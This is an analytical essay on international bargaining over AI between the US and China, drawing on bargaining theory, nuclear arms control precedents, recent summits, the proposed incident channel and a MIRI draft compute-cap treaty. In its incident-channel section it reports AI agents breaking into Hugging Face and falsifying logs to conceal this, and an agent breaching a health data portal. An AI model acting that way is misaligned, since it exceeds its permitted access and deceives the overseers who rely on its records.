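# Arms control and oil as models for international bargaining over AI

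## What states bargain over and how bargaining works

International bargaining over artificial intelligence (AI) includes the talks, draft treaties, trade rules and threats through which governments try to influence how other countries build and use AI. The United States and China matter most, as the two leading AI powers. Negotiators have little past experience with AI, so they and their advisers borrow ideas from nuclear arms control and oil. They borrow the idea of treaties that cap what rivals may hold from nuclear weapons, and the idea of rules that keep bomb-making materials from countries without a bomb from nuclear materials control. Oil is their model for how a country with a supply others need can sell it, ration it or cut it off. Whether any of these ideas work for AI depends partly on what AI is made of and partly on what makes deals between rivals possible.

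### The inputs

Developers build modern AI systems by having them learn from examples, rather than programming them line by line. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to this process, plus the skilled people who combine them. Data is the text, images and other material that the system learns from. Algorithms are the procedures, written in code, that determine the system's structure and how it learns. Compute is the amount of calculation used to build or run the system, and specialised chips supply it.

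An AI model learns during a training run, a computation that for a large system occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The run produces the model weights, a file of numbers. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

Chips are physical, so while one laboratory is using a chip, nobody else can use that capacity, and the owner can always unplug it. Data, algorithms and weights are non-rival, meaning many people can use them at once, and copying them costs almost nothing. Their owner can keep them secret but can't take them back after publication. Skilled people can't be copied, but they change jobs and countries and take what they know with them. In a free society, governments can influence them only at the margins, through visas and research money.

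Weights are a difficult case because anyone who obtains them avoids the expense of training. Training takes thousands of chips, whereas Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen. The weights are a file that a thief can steal or the developer can release as an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI and the resulting trained model on four properties: how easily outsiders can detect them, how easily a holder can exclude others from them, how easily anyone can measure them, and how few suppliers they have.

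| | Detectable | Excludable | Measurable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The top row explains why so many proposals for governing AI are proposals for governing chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depended on lithography machines, which print the circuits, from one Dutch company, ASML. The American firm Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre chips of this kind. Each of these is a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. More recent work such as *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) starts from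 the same account.

The ratings are judgements, though, and the raters acknowledge that they considered only deep learning, a branch of AI that needs a lot of compute, which favours the conclusion that compute matters. They also acknowledge that training spread over many smaller sites would be harder to detect, and that some specialised systems do dangerous things with little compute.

### Three instruments

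Governments have three rather different things they can do with these inputs, and debates about AI often run them together.

Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on weapons or military activity. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a formal model of a pause in AI development, uses Schelling and Halperin's 1961 definition of arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. Each side holds back because the other does, but would gain by secretly continuing, so the deal needs verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes this approach. It would let countries keep making and using AI chips as long as monitors track the chips and check what they are used for.

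An agreement of this type has three parts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026): rules, an institution to enforce them and settle disputes, and technical means of checking compliance. A common kind of rule applies only to training runs above a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. Negotiators can write the threshold as a total number of calculations or as calculations per second, and they then have to say which types of chip count.

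Non-proliferation measures aim to keep a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups. The countries that already have the technology make the agreement, but it restricts third parties, who may want something in return. Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal follows this pattern. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises it as a plan for member countries to regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and jointly restrict non-members' access to essential inputs.

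A country that controls an input can decide on its own whether to deny others access or sell it, and on what terms. It usually does this through an export control, a national rule that forbids sending goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires a licence to do so. In return for access, the country may want money, political alignment or a concession on another matter.

A government can use an export control to stop a technology from spreading or to win concessions from other states, but these purposes conflict in negotiations. The control can win concessions only if the government is willing to lift it, and lifting it gives up on stopping the spread. A government that has not decided which purpose the control serves will find it hard to judge what to accept in return for lifting it.

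### Why rivals can usually find a deal

Political scientists go back to James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) for the theory of when bargaining succeeds. War brings losses to both sides, whoever wins, so both would do better to agree beforehand on a settlement that reflects their chances of winning. Older explanations gave reasons why fighting might look attractive to a government, but they did not explain what stopped two governments from reaching such a settlement, which Fearon thought was the thing to explain.

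The arithmetic works just as well for a technology race. Two states compete for a prize worth 100, say the economic and military gains from having the most capable AI. If they race, the leader has a 60% chance of taking the whole prize, and racing costs each side 15. The race is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to the leader and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 to the rival. The leader will accept any deal that gives it at least 45. The rival will accept any deal that leaves it at least 25, in other words any deal that gives the leader at most 75. So the bargaining range, the set of deals that every party prefers to having no deal, runs from 45 to 75. (Exactly at 45 or 75, one side is merely indifferent.)

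In Fearon's notation, the leader's chance of winning is *p*, the two sides' costs are *c*A and *c*B, and the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B. Its width is the sum of the costs, 30 in the example, so a deal is easier to find when both sides fear the race more. If both governments decide that racing costs them 25 each, because a hurried system might cause a disaster that hurts everybody, the range widens to 35–85. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies this logic to AI, arguing that the more an agreement lowers the chance of catastrophe, the more a state loses by leaving it.

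The two sides still have to bargain over where in the 30-point range they settle. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, finds this tension in nuclear diplomacy. Both sides gain from a limit, but each wants terms that favor it, and a government that looks eager invites the other to demand more in return for signing. He also thinks the great powers currently feel little urgency because they have had no scare on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis. In the terms of the example, they estimate the costs as low, so the range looks narrow to them.

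Fearon's argument requires that there be a true probability of winning, that neither government be risk-seeking, and that the prize be divisible. Divisibility seems the weakest of these assumptions for AI, because many people think the winner of the race will take everything. Fearon considered the same objection in the case of a disputed throne, which two princes can't share, and did not find it very persuasive. States can make almost anything divisible by adding side payments or linking one issue to another. In AI, they can also divide chips, permitted compute and market access. This answer is weaker if one side believes the winner could later take back whatever it had paid, but the problem then is trust in the payment rather than whether the prize can be divided.

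### Why deals still fail

If a range nearly always exists, something must keep governments from using it. Fearon found two main reasons.

Private information can prevent a deal. Suppose the leader still puts its own chance at 60%, but the rival has made a secret discovery and puts its own chance at 75%. The leader will accept no less than 45 and the rival no less than 60. Those minimums add up to 105, so no division of the 100 available would satisfy both.

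The rival can't easily solve this problem by telling the leader about its discovery. A rival without a discovery would claim to have one too, so the leader has no reason to believe the claim, and proof might give the discovery away. Fearon's historical example is the war between Japan and Russia that began in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan couldn't change Russia's view by claiming that its army was strong, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

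A side may also not know how much racing would cost its rival. Suppose the leader doesn't know whether that cost is 15 or only 5. A rival with a cost of 5 refuses any deal that gives the leader more than 65. The leader can safely ask for 65, or ask for 75 and risk a race that is worth 45 to it. Asking for 75 gives the leader more on average if it is more than two-thirds sure that the rival's cost is 15. A sensible leader may therefore accept almost a one-in-three chance of a race that neither side wanted.

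With AI, the leading state's intentions may be hidden as well. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The state knows whether it would use that advantage to override its rival's sovereignty, but the rival doesn't, and may attack first to be safe. The leading state therefore has to prove that it would hold back, unlike the states in Fearon's earlier games, which tried to prove that they would fight.

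Fearon's other reason that deals fail is the commitment problem, in which one party will later have both the power and the motive to break the deal. This can happen even when neither side is hiding anything. His example is two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it.

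If whoever breaks the agreement first gains 20 percentage points, the leader's chance in the example is 80% when it breaks out first and 40% when the rival does. Breaking out first is then worth 65 to the leader and 45 to the rival. Those add up to 110, more than the 100 there is to divide, so no split gives both sides a reason to keep the agreement. With a gain of only 10 points, the figures are 55 and 35, and deals that give the leader between 55 and 65 will hold. Fearon doubted that such advantages often eliminate the range of workable deals by themselves. He thought it more likely that they narrow the range, which makes every other difficulty worse.

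The size of the head start matters a great deal when drafting an AI agreement, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes it the main question to ask of any design. Inspection shrinks a head start by revealing it early, but *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that a state may prefer an arms race to inspections that expose its secrets. A growing lead creates its own commitment problem, because the side falling behind fears the terms it will have to accept later.

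Analysts disagree about how likely such failures are to lead to war. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's reasons to superintelligence, gives more weight to commitment problems, and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war low in absolute terms, though higher when a state is trying to keep a monopoly than when others are trying to prevent one. There is no past case to test either view. The more usual result of a failed deal is that both sides race and end up worse off.

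### What an analogy is for

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, was a precedent for regulating technology. Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a history of the agency, is wary of this comparison. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she notes that the IAEA took over a decade to create after the Second World War, and that states adopted the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available.

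Comparisons of this kind have become a small literature. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. She sorts them into four problem areas:

- how societies first try to control a transformative technology, as when the physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret;
- international security and strategy, including deterrence;
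- international institutions and agreements, where the "IAEA for AI" is the stock proposal;
- safety regulation at home, with lessons from reactor licensing and nuclear liability law.

Replying to the usual objection that AI and nuclear weapons are too different, Hatz argues that comparing them has three uses that don't require much similarity. First, the comparison provides a vocabulary. For instance, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the US–China race with game theory, as strategists once modelled nuclear rivalry. Second, it provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which Moscow saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Third, it widens the set of options. Governments once seriously discussed handing the bomb to an international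 body, which makes bold ideas about AI easier to raise.

This is a fair defence of how scholars use the analogy, but it is weaker for negotiators. Hatz included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so her review shows how people use the analogy but not whether it leads them to good policy. She also says that copying a policy directly requires close similarity, and anyone who proposes inspectors for data centres or an embargo on chips is proposing to copy one.

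One can test each comparison by identifying the property that made the older arrangement work and checking whether the AI input has it. Inspectors can keep track of uranium because it is physical, countable and radioactive. Chips are physical and countable, but they emit no radiation that could be detected at a port. Weights have none of these properties. Sastry and colleagues also note that bomb designs have often proved useless to people without the material and the skills, whereas published weights let someone with moderate expertise bypass the large training run. The uranium comparison therefore partly fits chips but does not fit weights, and a single verdict on "AI" would miss that difference. For oil, one relevant property is that buyers burn it and have to buy more, while a chip keeps working for years after the sale.

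An agreement may also depend on relations between states that no feature of a chip can create. According to one explanation that Hatz reports, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small.

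## What governments have agreed on AI so far

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI at a series of summits since November 2023, and their officials have held at least two formal rounds of talks about it. The two countries have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about serious incidents, and to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans, but they have not agreed to any limit on what either may build.

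### From Woodside to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Biden wanted those talks and the return of military contacts, which China had cut off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Xi wanted relief from American restrictions. The United States had limited sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules four weeks before the summit. Xi told Biden that holding back Chinese technology deprived the Chinese people of their right to develop. He nevertheless agreed to both of Biden's requests, and Biden kept the chip rules. The leaders did not settle what the AI talks would cover. They announced no pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, though some newspapers had predicted one.

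American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for a day of talks on AI. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side. They wanted to compare approaches to AI safety and complain about Chinese misuse of AI, and they had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over American technology controls. The head of the foreign ministry's North America department, a diplomat rather than an AI specialist, led the Chinese delegation, which objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Each government then published its own account, but they issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round.

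The Americans saw this as a change of subject, but Beijing considers the chip controls part of the same discussion. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, issued in October 2023, states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". On those premises, a government that asks China to be careful with AI while trying to keep it from having the best AI is not acting out of concern for safety.

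Chinese officials and state media have kept to this argument. An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports, and urged it not to politicise technology. In the same month, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that all states have a legitimate right to use technology for peaceful purposes. According to El Balad's *الصين*, he also warned against stretching the idea of national security too far and building technological barriers.

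There was also a bargaining reason. The Americans wanted to discuss risk, but they refused to discuss their export controls on chips. Access to chips was what China most wanted in return, so the Chinese had little reason to discuss risk. Still, China has not made easing the controls a condition of every agreement. Six months after Geneva, it agreed to a statement on nuclear weapons with the controls still in place, and the United States tightened them again about two weeks later.

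In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it in May 2024. The statement therefore required a new concession only from China. Even this small concession was notable because China had suspended its nuclear arms control talks with Washington in July over American arms sales to Taiwan.

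The leaders did not define human control or provide a way to verify it. Their statement also does not cover software that detects an incoming missile or recommends a response, although an officer with a few minutes to decide may simply follow the recommendation. The leaders probably found the statement easy to make because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Little verification is needed when neither side is tempted to break a promise. Agreement would be harder to reach on uses of AI where acting faster than the enemy brings an advantage.

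### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that Washington publicized deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Both governments described a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" but meant different things by it.

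The two presidents agreed to launch talks on AI between their governments. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, which is a generous description because the presidents had only promised talks. Officials had still not fixed the dates in July, when the Washington Examiner published *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

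Chinese and American officials met in New York on 20 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side. Most of the agenda was trade, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one line at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called it the countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism.

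Diplomats and security officials conducted the Geneva talks. Having trade negotiators handle AI makes it easier to exchange a concession on AI for one on another issue, which the Geneva talks did not allow, but it also exposes the AI talks to disputes over tariffs and chips. The two governments' current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

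Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property, and Bessent had focused on creating a channel for reporting incidents. Trump was less keen than his officials. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that he was rejecting such guardrails in public while the talks went on. According to the Chinese account reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

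Before the summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators attributed the American interest to Washington's fear of losing ground. They also said that further chip controls would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

According to the White House fact sheet summarised in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the United States and China would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". A Chinese summary in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) lists almost the same terms, with the next meeting in November, but it calls the arrangement the China–US AI dialogue and uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout.

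"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House claimed that he and Xi had agreed to use it. Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, which falls short of agreeing to use it.

The dispute is mostly about prestige, but it could matter in practice. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. A future official could read "SI incidents" in that sense and argue that an accident with an ordinary AI system did not count, which the Chinese wording would not allow.

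Neither side conceded much in the September agreement. Trump accepted a joint channel with the country he most wants to beat, and Xi accepted, at least in principle, that an accident in a Chinese laboratory might be worth reporting to Washington. The published terms did not cover the chip controls or the development of new models.

### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which closed off one way for Chinese firms to rent computing power they could not buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

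Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these would be or when negotiators would start on them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that week, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

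Bessent also announced an understanding on military AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* quotes him telling CNBC that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These standards differ, since the first would cover a drone choosing one target, while the second might cover only the decision to launch an offensive.

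For now, the only source for the understanding is one American official's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that it appears in no written statement from the talks. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. That makes the understanding weaker than the Lima statement, which both governments published.

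It is not clear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. A Taiwanese newspaper article, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were still deciding the agenda and participants. Neither government is known to have published a result.

### What an incident channel needs

Accidents in summer 2026 made the channel's purpose clearer. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA, the American state broadcaster, described both cases as examples of the risk that Washington and Beijing face. The presidents had already agreed on the talks in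 May, but these cases made it much easier to explain what an incident might be.

Suppose Chinese-built agents did the same thing to an American hospital. Beijing would want to tell Washington quickly that it had not ordered an attack, but it would first have to know about the incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents.

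The existing rules only partly do this. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident puts lives at imminent risk. The 15-day reports go to the state's emergency services office, not to the federal officials who would be in touch with Beijing. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but its regulators wrote that rule with hacking and outages in mind.

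Even a strict law can't make a company report an incident it hasn't noticed. The Hugging Face attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts, and experts differ on where to put it. Triolo suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. The Australian breach would not meet Triolo's test, because it happened in neither country. A low threshold produces many alerts, each of which may expose something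 about a company's systems, while a high threshold may mean that the first alert arrives when the damage is already severe.

Triolo thought the channel would also need dedicated technical staff to answer alerts, and that they could be based in existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said the two leaders should be told quickly about any incident that touched nuclear command systems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

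The government receiving the alert also has to believe it. A state that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so the claim alone proves little. This is Fearon's problem of private information. An alert is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, or if it comes with technical evidence. But the sender may not want to share that evidence, and it may be unreliable if agents have falsified the logs.

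Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was a teleprinter link for written messages. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The following June, American and Soviet negotiators signed a memorandum that set up the link and specified its cable route, equipment and backup radio circuit. Each government agreed to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The agreement did not need a threshold, because leaders could use the link whenever they judged that there was an emergency, and each already knew what his own forces were doing.

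The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement may be a better model. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, and in 1967 some collided in the Sea of Japan. The two navies agreed to stop simulating attacks on each other's ships, to give notice of dangerous activities at sea and to exchange information about collisions through their naval attachés. They also met every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit the number or power of the ships.

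| | 1963 hotline | 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement | 2026 AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who communicates | Heads of government | Navies | Not announced |
| When to send a message | When a leader sees an emergency | After a collision; 3–5 days before dangerous activities | "Serious incidents", not defined |
| Rules of conduct | None | Yes, for ships and aircraft | None |
| Regular review | None | Every year | Possibly through the wider dialogue |

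The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked partly because the officers who followed its rules commanded the ships that caused the incidents. With AI, private companies cause the incidents, while governments send the alerts. A 1971 agreement between the same two countries is a closer model for deciding which incidents require an alert. It required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. AI incidents, however, have no marker as obvious as a detonation.

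A hotline also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that America leads in AI, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence, which seems a reasonable expectation of a channel without published procedures.

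### The wider forums

Most countries are not part of these talks. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that are open to them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly assessment of the evidence. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military AI. The United States objected when the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026. Governments meet in the Global Dialogue, and the Assembly scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

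China says that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, but it is also building its own body. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, at Shanghai's annual AI conference a year later. China also offers other countries open-weight models, which they can run without permission from an American company.

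Poorer states usually ask for computing power, training for their own specialists, and a say in the rules. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven non-UN international AI initiatives it examined. That year, more than 140 states, including the United States, co-sponsored China's General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Many states also want a treaty on autonomous weapons, which diplomats are discussing separately.

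### What binds

The US–China statements on AI, including the Lima statement and the September 2026 agreement, are political commitments rather than treaties, so either government can drop them without breaking international law. The hotline memorandum and the Incidents at Sea agreement, by contrast, were binding from the day they were signed. General Assembly resolutions like those that created the UN panel and dialogue do not oblige states to change how they build or use AI.

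The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it under Biden, but China did not. The convention binds a state only after the state ratifies it, and the state must then keep its use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not cover national defence, and it does not limit the compute or abilities of any model.

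## The case for agreed limits, as with nuclear arms

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles, although neither trusted the other and each could have destroyed the other within an hour. That agreement is a reason to think Washington and Beijing could agree to limit AI. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements over more than fifty years.

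Supporters of AI limits think the superpowers limited nuclear arms by capping things they could count, such as missile launchers, and did not restrict scientific knowledge. Advanced AI depends on chips, which can also be counted, so rivals could cap the computing done on them without agreeing about anything else.

### SALT and the INF Treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the United States had a large nuclear lead in the 1940s and 1950s and tried to keep it. Much of that lead disappeared in the 1960s. Both sides then looked for new advantages in bigger bombs, missiles with several warheads, and defences against incoming missiles, which made the standoff less stable.

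The talks produced two agreements in 1972. An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, which left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 on land and the United States with about 1,050. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting missiles down, and later to one. Limiting defences made sense because a country that could stop most of the retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through.

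Satellites could photograph missile silos but could not count the warheads on the missiles inside. The interim agreement did not limit warheads, and both sides spent the 1970s fitting several to each missile, so the arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed frozen. The agreement was set to last five years, but both governments kept observing it afterwards. SALT II, signed in 1979, never came into force, though both sides broadly kept to its ceilings until the United States abandoned them in 1986. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States left it in 2002.

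The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Soviet SS-20 missiles could reach Western European capitals in minutes, and American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach the western Soviet Union about as fast. Leaders on either side would have had almost no time to check whether a warning was real. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty by 1991. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of building a banned missile.

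The ban covered missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth 2022) points out that several Cold War treaties did this because a rule against nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify. Negotiators chose limits they could check, even when those limits also covered weapons that worried them less.

These treaties left technical knowledge intact. Engineers still knew how to build the missiles banned by the 1987 INF Treaty. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but scientists could still run any number of smaller tests and learn from them.

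### When arms control works

Scharre and Lamberth reviewed the historical record, from medieval crossbows to cluster bombs, and concluded that most weapons never become the subject of a successful agreement. They argue that arms control is most likely to succeed when it is both desirable and feasible.

How desirable a limit on a weapon is depends on how useful the weapon is, weighed against how horrible it seems. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes cruel injuries, harms civilians or risks setting off a war or an arms race. Usefulness counts for more. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, yet most states have given up gas while the nuclear powers have kept the bomb, because the bomb is decisive in a way that gas is not.

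Feasibility depends on four things:

- whether the agreement draws a clear line between what it allows and what it forbids;
- whether states are actually able to comply;
- whether they can tell if others are complying;
- how many states have to take part.

The rule "no gas" was clear and has mostly held, but rules about which targets submarines and bombers could attack collapsed in wartime. Scharre and Lamberth also found that an agreement's legal status made little difference. States kept their promises mainly because they feared the other side would respond in kind.

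Scharre and Lamberth thought a ban on all military uses of AI was hopeless, much as a promise of "no industrialization" would have been in the late nineteenth century. They saw more hope for limits on particular uses. But a missile with AI software looks the same as one without it. They suggested restricting specialised chips or large-scale computing as one way around this problem.

A cap on the largest training runs meets several of their conditions. A numerical limit is clear, and few countries can carry out such runs. The cap would also apply in peacetime, when states cope better with complicated rules. It does badly on desirability, though, because governments expect advanced AI to be extremely useful. The case for a cap therefore depends on persuading them that the most advanced systems could endanger whoever built them, and so would be much less valuable than they expect.

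Rules made in advance for a new technology tend to last longer when they address a weapon's purpose than when they rely on technical details. In 1899 governments banned shells that spread poison gas but did not mention canisters, and Germany released gas from canisters in the First World War. AI limits based on a compute threshold also rely on a technical detail, so they may not last as long.

### A draft treaty

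Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence would lead to human extinction if developers built it before learning how to control its goals. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked on technical AI safety before it began shifting to policy in 2023, as its staff recount in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

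The MIRI draft measures training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use, and its lowest threshold is 10²².

| Size of training run | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval | About a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | Developers may use only methods on an approved list |
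| Above 10²³, when it continues the training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned | Between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ by mid-2025 |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ |

A separate rule would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and move them to these facilities. After that, they would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The two rules support each other. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a banned run on an undeclared cluster would take at least two years.

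The United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council, each with a veto. Other countries could join the agreement, and its members would deny chips to those that stayed out. People could keep using existing AI models, and the technical staff could approve exceptions for things like medical AI and self-driving cars.

This resembles SALT until the drafters turn to research. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ does today. Developers could then use unmonitored chips to train, in a week, a model that the treaty was meant to prevent. As with multiple warheads, the parties cap only what they can count, so progress shifts elsewhere.

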